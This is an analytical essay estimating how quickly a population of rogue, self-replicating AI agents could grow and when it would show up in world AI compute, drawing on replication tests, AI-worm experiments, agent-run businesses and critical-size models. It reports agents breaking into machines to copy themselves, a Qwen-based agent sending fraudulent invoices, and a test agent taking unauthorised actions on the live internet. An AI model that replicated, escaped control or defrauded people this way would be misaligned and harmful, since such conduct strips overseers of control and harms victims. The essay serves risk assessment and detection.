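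Even 13,000 copies would be hard to see in world totals. At two H100s each, they would occupy 26,000 chips, which is 0.16 per cent of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 and 0.07 per cent of the roughly 40 million a year later. But the population would fill 1 per cent of the larger stock three and a half hours later and all of it another six hours after that, so the whole process would take less than a day.

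Nobody expects this, if only because suitable machines are scarce, and Palisade calls the simulator's figure an upper limit. The 13,000 figure also has a less obvious problem, which would remain even if targets were unlimited.

In Palisade's tests, Opus 4.6 installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than a copy of itself, because it can't copy its own weights from the servers that hold them. A population that began this way would consist of one agent running on Opus and a growing number running on Qwen. Qwen's measured success rate was 19 per cent at best, so applying Opus's 81 per cent to the copies would overstate the ability they showed.

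The simulator appears to do that. Palisade lists its settings as the number of targets, the network speed, the time horizon and the replication success rate, with no separate rate for the copies. The arithmetic also fits. At 45 minutes per round, the middle of Palisade's range of 30 to 60, twelve hours allow sixteen rounds, and 1.81^16 is about 13,300. Other settings might produce the same total, but Qwen copies replicating at Qwen's measured rates would fall far short of it.

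The table below shows the shortfall, assuming that rounds still take 45 minutes and that one Opus agent adds Qwen copies, which then spread at their own rate. The last column gives the time to reach 200,000 instances, which would use 400,000 H100s at two per instance.

| Success rate of the copies | Instances after 12 hours | Time to 1% of a stock of 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 81%, the same as Opus | 13,300 | 15 hours |
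| 19%, Qwen's first-hop rate | 66 | 46 hours |
| 6%, Qwen's third-hop rate | 22 | 5 days |

The most quotable number in the study is probably 200 times too high for the agents that Palisade tested, but correcting it makes surprisingly little difference to the date at which the population would become visible. Sixty-six instances after twelve hours would be an unremarkable incident, but on the same assumptions they would be using 1 per cent of the world's AI compute a day and a half later.

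The 81 per cent can be read more charitably, because Palisade tested Opus and GPT to estimate an upper bound for what freely downloadable models will achieve as they catch up. A downloadable model that matched Opus 4.6 could install itself, and its copies would keep the full rate. A rogue Opus could do the same only if it obtained its own weights, and each copy might then need much more hardware. The simulator's result is therefore better read as a forecast for a future downloadable model than as a result for Opus.

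The remaining objection is that the targets were weak. Futurism quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, who compared test environments like these to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. He is surely right that real targets would slow the growth, but the population could still show within days if the slowdown were large. If Opus 4.6's doubling time were ten times longer in the real world, reaching 400,000 instances would take seven and a half days instead of 18 hours. It would take two and a half months only if the doubling time were a hundred times longer.

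A larger starting population could bring the date forward again. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that experts worried less about an AI running wild than about criminals using such agents. If criminals lost control of their agents, the resulting rogue population could start with more than one instance. Starting with a thousand would bring the date forward by about four days, even at ten hours per doubling.

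### Later measurements in 2026

Palisade's chain did not show whether older instances would keep adding new ones. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested this a month later in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They released a single agent into an isolated network of 33 machines, left it for a week, and repeated the experiment 15 times. As in Palisade's tests, every machine had at least one security flaw and no active defences. But the agents had to find their own targets, and both old and new copies kept attacking.

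The agents took about five days to reach half the network and had spread to an average of 20.4 machines after a week. If growth had followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 33 machines, half the network would be five doublings from the start, which puts the early doubling time at about a day. The fit is rough because growth was closer to linear at first and then slowed. Still, a population that doubled once a day would need nearly 19 days to reach 400,000 instances, so it would take weeks to become visible even if it were surrounded by defenceless targets.

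Guan and colleagues attribute their agents' slow pace to the hundreds of calls to the language model that each target required, and they expect it to quicken as hardware and models become more efficient. Repeated failure was not the cause. They report that 44 per cent of all attempts gained full control of the target, and that 88 per cent of those targets then received a working copy. The combined success rate of about 39 per cent is better than the 33 per cent that Qwen3.6-27B achieved for Palisade, and with 50-minute attempts it would give a doubling time of under two hours. Palisade had named the target in the prompt, so its agents did not have to search for one.

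Most of those 20 machines would not count as full instances here, because only five of the 33 were meant to have AI chips. The others relied on a model running elsewhere. For practical reasons, the researchers served the model from a shared pool of chips during the main experiment, which they acknowledge may have sped up the spread. In a separate test with real chips attached, the agent set up both the model and a working copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (69 per cent). That test did not measure how fast a population of these copies would grow.

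In October, Zhou and Freeman found an even higher success rate. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. That is 39 of 40 machines. The model it installed had only 8 billion parameters, so here too the agent was stronger than the model it installed. The researchers had also simplified the tests.

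They also found that when each generation of agents passed its debugging notes to the next, the share of successful installations rose from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent, according to 华尔街见闻. Palisade's rates fell from hop to hop, and a forecast based on them would assume that later generations do no better than the first. If copies can learn from earlier attempts, q might rise as the population grows. At 50 minutes per attempt, an increase from 45 to 84 per cent would cut the doubling time from 93 minutes to 57.

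A population running on cheap household devices, which concern Zhou and Freeman most, would not become visible in world compute use just because it doubled quickly. They considered a network of 2 million such devices, about the peak size of the Kimwolf botnet (a network of hijacked devices). With 15 devices per copy, it could run 133,000 copies of a 26-billion-parameter model, about 17 doublings from a single copy. Together, those copies would have about the computing power of 40 H100s, or one millionth of the world's stock.

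## The view that growth would take months

In the laboratory tests behind the fastest estimates, the researchers supplied the machines. Outside a laboratory, a rogue agent would have to find or pay for each new machine itself. Those who expect slow growth argue that getting machines, much more than the hour or so an agent needs to copy itself, would limit how fast the population grows.

### Paying for each new instance

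Suppose a population rents all its hardware and has no money except what its instances earn. Each instance has a surplus of s dollars a day after paying for its own compute, and a new one costs c dollars up front. Together, N instances save N × s dollars a day, which pays for N × s/c new ones. So

dN/dt = N × s/c

and the doubling time is

D = ln 2 × c/s.

At $2 an hour, an H100 costs $48 a day. If the provider requires a month's rent in advance, c is $1,440, and the instance then pays $48 a day to stay a month ahead. An instance that earns $60 a day has a surplus of $12, so it needs 120 days to pay for another instance. The population doubles every 83 days. If each instance earns $480 a day, the population doubles every 2.3 days.

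| Earnings per instance per day | Surplus per day | Doubling time | Time from 1 to 400,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48 or less | none | no growth | never |
| $60 | $12 | 83 days | 4.2 years |
| $96 | $48 | 21 days | 13 months |
| $192 | $144 | 7 days | 4 months |
| $480 | $432 | 2.3 days | 6 weeks |

The price of a chip drops out of this calculation. If an instance earns r times what it costs to run, and pays its rent P days ahead, then

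D = ln 2 × P/(r − 1).

With a month's advance payment, the doubling time D is longer than a month only if r is between 1 and about 1.7, or earnings are between $48 and $81 a day. Below that range the population runs out of money, and well above it the population doubles in days. Earnings can therefore finance slow growth only if agents are just good enough to support themselves.

Much of the 83 days also comes from the advance payment. If the provider required one day's rent in advance instead of thirty, the same $12 surplus would double the population every 2.8 days. Other factors lengthen the doubling time. Providers may take time to check a new customer's identity, for example, and some attempts to rent a machine will fail after the agent has spent money on them. If half of the up-front spending is wasted, c doubles, and so does D.

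Earnings per instance would probably fall as the population grew. At $480 a day each, 400,000 instances would take in $192 million a day, or about $17.5 billion a quarter, which is a tenth of what the world spends on cloud infrastructure. The instances would have to find enough customers or victims to pay them that much, and would compete with each other for them. So a population might double every few days while it was small and still take months to reach 1 per cent of the world's AI compute.

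### What agents earn when left to make money

Agents in published experiments have mostly lost money. The newest test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email, and the agents could start sub-agents.

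All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, and sold nothing. Some of the other businesses made sales. Andon Labs lists Santa Picked Up, which made four and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two and lost $503.

Three days is very little time to make a new business profitable, and plenty of human founders would have failed too. The rules also excluded methods a rogue agent might use. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to give refunds easily, and had to offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

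Bottleneck Labs, which also runs experiments with autonomous businesses, set fewer limits. In its *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over an existing iPhone app with 61 users and had 24 hours to grow it. The app gained five users and no revenue. The balance fell from $350 to $250.50, and Bottleneck Labs put the total loss at $447.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) repeated the experiment with seven leading models, each with $300, its own computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours their combined revenue was zero. They had spent about $2,800 on running the models and $360 on other things, or $150 per agent per day. Almost all had chosen to sleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours without a break. Sleeping saves money for an agent that pays by the token, but not for one that rents a chip at $48 a day whether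 it works or not.

Zero revenue may be too low an estimate for an agent willing to commit fraud. One of the seven agents, running on Qwen 3.8, sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, so it is unknown how many people would have paid. If that agent's costs were average, collecting less than 4 per cent of the total would have covered them. It is much less clear that the agent could have repeated this every week, since its email providers had already blocked it for sending too many messages.

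Longer experiments have involved physical businesses, which are a poorer guide. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a café in Stockholm where an agent gave the staff instructions and people did the physical work. In about its first month, the café sold $5,700 of goods and spent more than $16,000, partly on 3,000 rubber gloves and on canned tomatoes that it didn't use in any dish. Andon Labs, which ran the experiment, hoped the loss was mainly due to set-up costs. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the company's shop in San Francisco was also losing money in September. An earlier vending machine run by an agent went bankrupt after journalists persuaded the agent to give away all its stock.

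None of these agents had a positive surplus, so the formula gives no doubling time for them. On this evidence, a population that had to earn its rent lawfully would shrink. The $48 a day may also be too low a target. GPT-5.6 Sol's agent read 320.7 million tokens in its 24 hours. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the price of GLM-5.2, a strong model that anyone can download, as $1.40 per million input tokens, or $0.26 for repeated text that the provider has stored. At those prices, the reading alone would have cost between $83 and $449.

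### Tests of obtaining money and compute

Results on RepliBench are more favourable for the same abilities. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2025, gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

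The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying compute from a cloud provider. The five best models did better at simplified versions of these early steps than at the later steps of copying themselves onto the new hardware and keeping access to it. If money were the main obstacle, one would expect almost the reverse.

However, the two kinds of test measure different things. A RepliBench task requires an agent to complete a step only once, in a simplified setting. An agent that pays for its own compute must earn more from real customers than it spends, for as long as it runs. An agent could be very good at buying compute but lack the money to do it. AISI itself judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions.

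The RepliBench scores are from the third quarter of 2025, so today's models would probably do better. AISI does not appear to have published newer scores. But the business tests of November 2026 used some of the strongest models available, and the models still made no profit. Progress on RepliBench's tests of obtaining resources has evidently not yet led to income.

Failures at individual steps would not be enough to slow growth to months either. Suppose that each of RepliBench's four stages succeeds 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. An attempt would then pass all four about 13 per cent of the time. If each instance can make one attempt a day, the population doubles in just under six days. Growth would slow to months only if attempts were much rarer, because each one costs money or because suitable machines are hard to find.

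### Finding a machine with a suitable chip

A rogue agent that runs on other people's machines pays no rent, but most machines, such as ordinary web servers and office computers, have far too little GPU memory to run a large model. GLM-5.2, for example, has 753 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 753 gigabytes. That is more than nine H100s can hold, so the model needs two standard eight-chip servers. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter reduces this to five H100s.

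There seems to be no public count of how many servers with AI chips an intruder could reach, so the shares used here are invented to show how a scarcity of chips would affect growth. Suppose each instance makes 29 attempts a day, about the rate in Palisade's tests, and a third of its attempts on machines with a suitable chip succeed. If one machine in a hundred has such a chip, the population doubles every seven days. If only one in a thousand does, the population doubles every 72 days and takes 3.7 years to reach 400,000 instances.

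This probably overstates the delay, because it assumes that an agent spends as long on an unsuitable machine as on a suitable one. A competent agent would learn to give up sooner. But the scarcity of suitable machines also limits how large the population can become. If the five largest owners still hold 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, about 11.6 million H100-equivalents belong to everybody else. A population that could take over one in a thousand of those would level off at 11,600 instances, after 13.5 doublings, far below 1 per cent of the world's stock. This is only a rough limit, because the population could grow larger by breaking into the accounts of customers who rent chips from the five companies.

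Far more machines can run smaller models. Zhou and Freeman estimate that, if small models (30 billion parameters or fewer) keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's ability to replicate by the end of 2026. A 26-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up 13 gigabytes. That fits on the graphics card of a good gaming computer, so a rogue agent of that size would not need a data centre.

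Unfamiliar hardware may not be much of an obstacle either. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with only 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Conventional malware usually runs only on the devices its author designed it for, whereas an agent can try to work out how a new device works.

This weakens the argument that a shortage of machines would slow a population's growth, but not the argument that the population would take a long time to show in world compute use. It takes about 50,000 household devices to match one H100, so a population would need 20 billion devices, more than two for every person alive, to match 1 per cent of the world's AI chips. Gaming computers are far more powerful, but Epoch AI doesn't include their graphics cards in the stock it counts, so even a very large population running on them would not change the use of data centre chips.

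Nolan notes that the largest models have to run in data centres, where their developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down. A population of large models would therefore grow slowly, on scarce and monitored machines.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

The most detailed picture of growth over months is a fictional scenario with numbers, Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025). It is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress. In Ånestrand's version, a developer releases the weights of a model that can replicate itself in mid-2026. Some people run the model carelessly, and others deliberately send out copies, often with cryptocurrency to get them started.

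By November 2026, about 100,000 rogue instances are running. Around 70 per cent focus on earning money and spend most of it on more compute. Another 20 per cent are cyberwarfare agents that began with state resources, and the rest have other aims, some destructive. In early 2027 the population reaches about 1 million, even though governments are shutting down the most harmful instances and have begun to require cloud providers to carry out strict identity checks.

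Growing from 100,000 to 1 million takes 3.3 doublings. If the population reaches 1 million between mid-February and the end of March, it doubles every four to six weeks. The formula for growth funded by earnings, with a month's rent paid in advance, then gives a net income of $72 to $84 a day per instance, which is 50 to 75 per cent more than the cost of running it. Actual earnings would have to be higher, because Ånestrand's instances also face shutdowns and send part of their income to the people who launched them.

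The earlier growth is much faster, and its rate depends on how many instances were launched at the start. If the wave began on 1 July and reached 100,000 by the middle of November, a population descended from a single instance would have had to double every eight days. A doubling time of five weeks would have allowed just under four doublings, so people would have had to launch about 6,600 instances at the beginning. Ånestrand assumes many separate launches, so the 100,000 is not a forecast of what one escaped agent could become in four or five months. At five weeks per doubling, one agent would need 19 months to reach 100,000.

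November 2026 has now passed, and nothing publicly known comes close to 100,000. One of the more serious incidents on record, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, was much smaller. The institute ran a cybersecurity test 122 times in the summer of 2026, and in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute had launched the agents itself, and they were nothing like a self-supporting population.

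The date in Ånestrand's scenario was almost certainly wrong. The instances in it run scams, attack infrastructure and cause a brief public panic, and people would very likely have noticed a population that behaved like this. A hidden population of 100,000 is barely possible, because at one H100 each it would use 0.25 per cent of the world's AI compute, which is too little to show in the totals.

The growth rate could still be right. Nobody has been able to measure it, because the wave Ånestrand describes has not started. It seems not to have started because agents don't earn enough. In the scenario, most rogue instances pay for themselves, but the agents that people set up to make money in 2026 lost money.

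Ånestrand also expects the growth to end, and a separate "Rogue AI Count Forecast" estimates where the population would level off. The population has not yet reached that level in November 2026. The discussion under the scenario puts the limit at a few million instances at most, because a model as capable as the scenario's Agent-2 needs so much hardware. Four million instances running on one H100 each would take up a tenth of the world's current stock. A population that size would be visible, but reaching it would take most of a year, even with thousands of launches at the start.

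### How the price could fall away

Slow growth financed by earnings may not stay slow. Raising an instance's income eightfold, from $60 to $480 a day, cuts the doubling time by a factor of 36. Near the break-even point, even a small rise in income can greatly change the growth rate. An instance earning $45 a day slowly loses money, while a population whose instances each earn $96 a day doubles every three weeks. Models that are cheaper to run have the same effect as higher earnings, because the growth rate depends only on the ratio of income to running costs.

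Earnings could also rise suddenly. An online shop that is nearly good enough sells almost nothing, so an agent might improve for a long time with little change in its income and then start making money quite quickly. If the best commercial models reached that point first, downloadable ones might follow soon after. In 2025, AISI estimated that downloadable models were four to eight months behind.

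*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a forum essay about agents that pay for their own compute, gives a chance of about 35 per cent that something like a flood of such agents happens in the next few years. It predicts that people will launch large numbers of them as soon as the returns beat those of ordinary investments.

The invented example of $60 a day shows how strong that incentive would be. A surplus of $12 a day on $1,440 is a return of 25 per cent a month, and reinvesting it would multiply the money 21-fold in a year. People who believed in such returns would put in their own money rather than wait 120 days for each instance to earn enough to start another, and the population would grow much faster than its own earnings allowed. Agents that stayed under their owners' control would not be rogue, but with thousands of people launching them, some would probably not stay under it.

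People already give agents considerable sums. Komando.com's *World's first AI store manager* (2026) reports that the agent behind the San Francisco shop received $100,000. That would pay a month's rent in advance for 69 instances. Starting with 69 instances instead of one skips six doublings, which saves about 17 months at 83 days per doubling. Ånestrand's scenario implies 6,600 launches, which would need about $9.5 million in advance rent. A few thousand enthusiasts could easily supply that.

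Start-up money only lets the population start larger, though. It cannot keep a loss-making population growing. Paying for 400,000 instances for a single month would take $576 million. Few organisations could spend that much, and those that could would have little reason to spend it on agents they did not control.

A comment under *The Agentic Clusterfuck* gives probably the best economic argument against self-funding populations. A rogue agent that sells its work has to compete with companies that run equally good agents on cheaper compute. The lower estimate of what OpenAI paid for an H100-equivalent in 2025 is $1.74 an hour. If competition pushed an agent's earnings down to that level, it would make about $42 a day, and an instance paying $48 a day for compute would lose $6. Better models wouldn't help, because the companies would have them too. The comment extends the argument to crime,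 where cartels and hostile intelligence agencies could also run agents more cheaply than a lone rogue.

The argument fails if the rogue agent pays nothing for its compute. An instance on stolen hardware makes a profit at any price, and it can keep running without earning anything. Another commenter under the same essay makes this point about worms that run downloadable models on the machines they take over, and predicts that the first such worm will appear outside a laboratory by July 2027.

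The security company GajShield reports that attackers stole a key belonging to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and used about $600,000 worth of AI credits. That sum would pay a month's rent in advance for 417 instances, the population after 8.7 doublings. But such credits buy answers from a company's model, not chips on which an agent could install a copy of itself. An agent that depended on them could multiply only while the company kept serving it.

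## The view that a small population dies out and only a large one grows

A rogue agent could copy itself quickly and still fail to start a growing population, because copies also disappear. In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka published a model in which a small group of agents dies out while a larger group of the same agents grows. If they are right, a single escaped instance may never become visible in world compute use, and the number of agents that start together could matter more than how fast each one works.

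### Agents that work alone

They start from the basic doubling formula, which assumes that instances work independently. Under this formula, a population grows only if q, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is greater than μ/κ, where μ is the share of the population lost during each attempt and κ is the number of instances that a success adds. This threshold does not depend on the population's size. If each success adds one instance and a fifth of the population is lost during each attempt, agents that succeed 19 per cent of the time will die out whether there are ten of them or ten million.

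*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) applies the same condition to agents that must ask permission to start other agents. An agent that asks b times, with probability p of approval each time, has bp successors on average, so the population stays contained only if p is below 1/b. If each agent makes ten requests, a control that refuses 85 per cent of them still allows an average of 1.5 successors per agent. With three successors per agent, the populations that escaped containment reached 100,000 agents in a median of 11 generations.

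Whether a real population would be above or below the line depends on the loss rate, which nobody seems to have measured. Palisade cites a median time of ten days to detect an intrusion, which can serve as a rough substitute. If half of all instances disappear every ten days and an attempt takes 50 minutes, the population loses only 0.24 per cent of its members during each attempt, and a success rate of one in 400 is enough to replace them. Even the weakest result in Palisade's tests, 6 per cent, is far above that. At the same loss rate, the agents need to succeed 6.7 per cent of the time if an attempt takes a day, and 29 per cent if it takes five days.

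The argument that small populations die out holds only if attempts are slow or defenders are quick. To lose 20 per cent of its members per 50-minute attempt, a population would have to lose half of them every 2.6 hours. Defenders may be even slower than usual against a population on household devices, because Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to be hard to shut down.

### Bad luck with very few instances

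A very small population can also die out by chance, even when the average grows. Let each instance make two attempts to start another and then stop, and let each attempt succeed 60 per cent of the time. That gives 1.2 successors per instance. For the whole line to die out, each attempt must either fail or start a line that later dies out. The probability s of this satisfies

s = (0.4 + 0.6s)^2

and the smaller solution, which is the relevant one, is 4/9. A single instance therefore fails to start a lasting population 44 per cent of the time. Ten instances all fail with probability (4/9)^10, or about 3 in 10,000.

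This kind of extinction soon stops mattering as the population grows. It can't explain why a population of several hundred would shrink, so Crawley and Tanaka use collaboration to explain that.

### From goldfish to a critical size

Ecologists call it an Allee effect when animals do better in larger numbers. In *The Social Life of Animals*, W. C. Allee describes an experiment with goldfish in water poisoned with colloidal silver. Over seven rounds, ten fish sharing one litre lived for 507 minutes on average, while ten fish kept in a litre each lived for 182. Slime from the fish turned much of the silver into a less toxic form, and ten fish in one litre produced enough slime to help one another.

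All the goldfish died, so the experiment shows a benefit from company but not a critical size. A strong Allee effect requires a critical size, below which the population shrinks and above which it grows.

Crawley and Tanaka get this result by letting the agents work on one shared attempt. They treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions, where each further step multiplies the number of paths to check. They assume that searching a little deeper always solves the same share of the cases that are still failing. The cost of searching rises exponentially with depth, so the chance of failure falls only slowly as the agents do more work. If N agents do N times the work of one agent, then

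1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

where p(N) is the group's chance of success, p_ref is its chance at some tested size N_ref, and β is the collaboration gain. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a joint success adds κ instances for every existing one. With attempts of length τ, this gives

τ × dN/dt = N × (κp(N) − μ).

The population neither grows nor shrinks when p(N) equals μ/κ. Solving for N gives the critical size:

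N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β).

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, the population needs a 20 per cent success rate to hold steady, and β is 0.035. The critical size is then 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents.

Collaboration helps only slightly in this example, since each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by 2.4 per cent of its previous value. Even this small gain means that a laboratory could test 16 agents, find that the group would shrink, and miss that 500 of the same agents would grow. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to increase group sizes gradually, in controlled environments, and measure the success rate at each size.

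### Why a constant doubling time gives the wrong date

The model also changes the calculation of when a population becomes visible, because growth speeds up as it gets larger. The table extends the example with κ = 1 and μ = 0.2. The last column gives the doubling time, in attempt-lengths, at the population's growth rate at that size.

| Instances | Chance of success | Net change per attempt | Doubling time |
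|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −10% | none, shrinking |
| 463 | 20% | 0 | none |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +2.1% | 33 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% | 8.5 |
| 100,000 | 33.7% | +13.7% | 5.1 |
| 400,000 | 36.9% | +16.9% | 4.1 |

In the model, the population takes 81 attempt-lengths to grow from 1,000 to 400,000, when it uses 1 per cent of the world's AI compute. If an attempt lasts a day, that is less than three months. An analyst who saw the population at 1,000 and assumed that it would keep doubling every 33 attempt-lengths would expect the same growth to take 282 attempt-lengths, or more than nine months.

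Working backwards produces the opposite error. Someone who found 10,000 instances doubling every 8.5 days would conclude that there had been 1,000 of them 28 days earlier, but in the model the population was that size 51 days earlier. An investigation that went back only 28 days could miss almost half of the relevant period.

### Starting with 10,000 agents

A lone instance below the critical size would leave very little trace. If each instance has 0.9 successors on average, its line will average about ten instances in total before it dies out, too few to show up in any measure of world compute use. On this view, most escapes of a single instance might end without anyone outside the affected companies noticing.

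However, large groups of agents already exist. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents that worked at the same time on a famous problem about the motion of fluids. They could communicate with one another and solved the problem about 88 hours after the first agents started. A related problem took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours. With the numbers in the example, a group of 100 would shrink by 4.4 per cent per attempt, while a group of 10,000 would start at more than 20 times the critical size.

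OpenAI monitored these agents and kept them isolated, and they were not a rogue population. But a rogue group of that size, with one H100-equivalent per agent, would skip the first 13.3 of the 18.6 doublings from one agent to 400,000. At three days per doubling, it would reach 400,000 in 16 days instead of 56.

Such a group would have difficulty keeping its hardware. Agents that work together for a company run on chips the company controls, so the company can stop all of them at once rather than a fifth of the population at a time. To survive, the agents would need somewhere else to run, and renting 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs $480,000 a day. In the example, the population could still grow if about one in twenty found new hardware, since that would leave around 500 instances. A group of 100 would start below the critical size even if all of them found new hardware.

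### How much the critical size depends on the assumptions

Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and do not claim to know whether any current group is near a critical size. The figure of 463 is illustrative, and small changes to the inputs change it a lot.

The loss rate has an especially large effect on the critical size. With everything else in the example unchanged, the critical size is 82 instances at a loss of 15 per cent per attempt, about 21,000 at 30 per cent, and 1.7 million at 40 per cent. Defenders who doubled the loss rate from 20 to 40 per cent would put even a group of 10,000 far below the critical size. This is probably the model's most encouraging result for anyone trying to contain a population.

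The model also holds the loss rate constant as the population grows, but even a small rise would change the result. Above the critical size in the example, each doubling raises the chance of success by less than two percentage points, so the population would never grow if each doubling also raised the loss rate by two points.

The share of instances lost each day could instead fall as the population grows. Suppose a security team can remove 100 instances a day, however many there are, and the population would otherwise grow by 10 per cent a day. The population then shrinks if it starts below 1,000 instances and grows if it starts above that. It therefore has a critical size even if the agents don't collaborate.

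A less obvious problem is that the model makes the gain from a success proportional to the size of the group. If κ is 1, a joint success by 10,000 agents opens up room for 10,000 more, and one by a million opens up room for a million more. A single break-in might do this if it exposed a flaw shared by a huge number of machines, but many would expose only one cluster. If each success instead added 1,000 instances regardless of the group's size, the example would have no critical size. Small groups would grow on average, because one success would make them much larger, and the population would level off at about 1,100, where losses equal additions.

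Instances that share one attempt also succeed or fail together, which doesn't appear in the equation because it follows the average. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. At 1,000 instances, about 22 attempts in 100 succeed. If that rate stayed the same, a typical run of 100 attempts would multiply the population by 1.8^22 × 0.8^78, or about 0.011, reducing 1,000 instances to about 11. The average still rises because a few very lucky populations become enormous.

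For a typical population to grow under these rules, the chance of success has to exceed 27.5 per cent, which takes about 7,800 instances, not 463. A population of 10,000 is only slightly above this threshold. The agents could reduce the role of luck by splitting into separate teams, but smaller teams succeed less often. The doubling times in the table are therefore shorter than one group working together would normally achieve.

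### Do more agents really succeed more often?

The critical size depends on a success rate that rises with the number of agents, but the evidence for that rise comes from other tasks. Crawley and Tanaka point to OpenAI's results on mathematics problems, where more compute raised the success rate, and to a study of software tasks with up to 1,024 agents. Neither measured whether a larger group is better at adding working instances.

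The closest data come from SEC-Bench Pro, a test of whether agents can produce a working attack on a known software flaw. OpenAI reported results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents at five settings for how much the model reasons. Crawley and Tanaka fit their curve to each setting and get collaboration gains from 0.025 to 0.069. In the example, these gains give critical sizes from about 1,800 down to 88. On a test of difficult web searches, the gains are 0.113 or more, and the critical size drops below 50. Each fit uses only three points, and Crawley and Tanaka warn against extending the curves to larger groups, which the example does by going from 16 agents to 463.

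Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the paper, but Naam (2026) disputes the general idea that very large groups can do much harder tasks in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He argues that adding agents mostly makes work faster, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether.

Crawley and Tanaka's appendix shows what would happen if he is right. In one variant, the group's useful work levels off as it grows past roughly 1,500 agents, perhaps because all the results have to go through one coordinator. The critical size rises only from 463 to about 550. But if the collaboration gain is below about 0.026, as it was at one of the five SEC-Bench Pro settings, groups of every size shrink. In another variant, agents in very large groups interfere with one another, and only populations between 761 and 2,610 grow. Allee similarly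 argued that overcrowding can harm animals as much as isolation. Agents could presumably avoid overcrowding by splitting into smaller groups or leaving some agents idle.

Working faster might give larger groups an advantage even if they were no better at solving hard problems, so Naam's point about speed helps his side less than it may seem to. Instances run out of money or get caught at a certain rate per day, however many attempts they make, so a group that works faster loses fewer members per attempt. If the agents in the example finished in half the time, the loss per attempt would fall from 20 per cent to 10.6 per cent, and the critical size from 463 to 19.

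### When escapes keep happening

The discussion so far covers a rogue population that gains only the agents it adds itself. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) considers the case where new agents keep escaping from an authorised population. The total can then stay steady or grow even if every line of escaped agents eventually dies out, because new lines replace the old ones.

If each rogue instance has b successors on average, with b below 1, and F new instances escape in each generation, the population settles at F/(1 − b). With b at 0.8 and ten escapes per generation, there are about 50 rogue instances at any time. At the same b, holding the population at 400,000 would take 80,000 escapes per generation, so a few escapes per generation would not make it visible.

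The rogue population can grow without limit if the authorised population is growing and a constant share of its agents escape. But then the rogue population eventually grows only as fast as the authorised one. If the number of ordinary agents doubled every five and a half months, as the world's capacity to run them recently has, so would the number of rogue ones. Their share of all agents would stay constant. Even a fairly large constant share is very hard to see in a total, and analysts would come to treat it as part of the background.

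Cadotte also shows that two lines of agents that would each die out alone can grow together. One might be good at getting credentials and the other at finding computing power. In his example, each line shrinks by a quarter per generation on its own. If the population starts with one unit of each, it grows from 2 to 128 units in 15 generations, while either line alone would fall to about 0.01. So one kind of agent failing to spread is weak evidence about what a mixture would do.

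Repeated escapes could also carry a population past Crawley and Tanaka's critical size, which is 463 instances in their example. Below that size, the population has a net loss of at most five instances in the time one attempt takes, and the loss is greatest at about 170 instances. If ten new instances joined during each attempt, the population would on average pass 463 after about 70 attempts and could then grow without further escapes. This works only if the newcomers can find the existing instances and work with them. Newcomers that never made contact would die out separately, however long the escapes continued.

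## The view that single accounts give the population away first

A rogue instance runs on someone's machine, sends data over their network and usually adds to someone's bill. One more busy H100 is one part in 40 million of the world's stock, but it can be the largest item on a small company's cloud bill. If the people closest to an instance notice it, the population could be discovered after a few doublings, weeks before it showed up in any world total. On this view, analysts should watch single accounts rather than world totals.

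### How an alarm on one bill works

An anomaly baseline consists of a measure's usual level and the amount by which it usually varies. Analysts commonly express the variation as a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. They then set an alarm above the usual level, often by three standard deviations. If the variation follows a bell curve, about one reading in 740 will set off a three-deviation alarm by chance.

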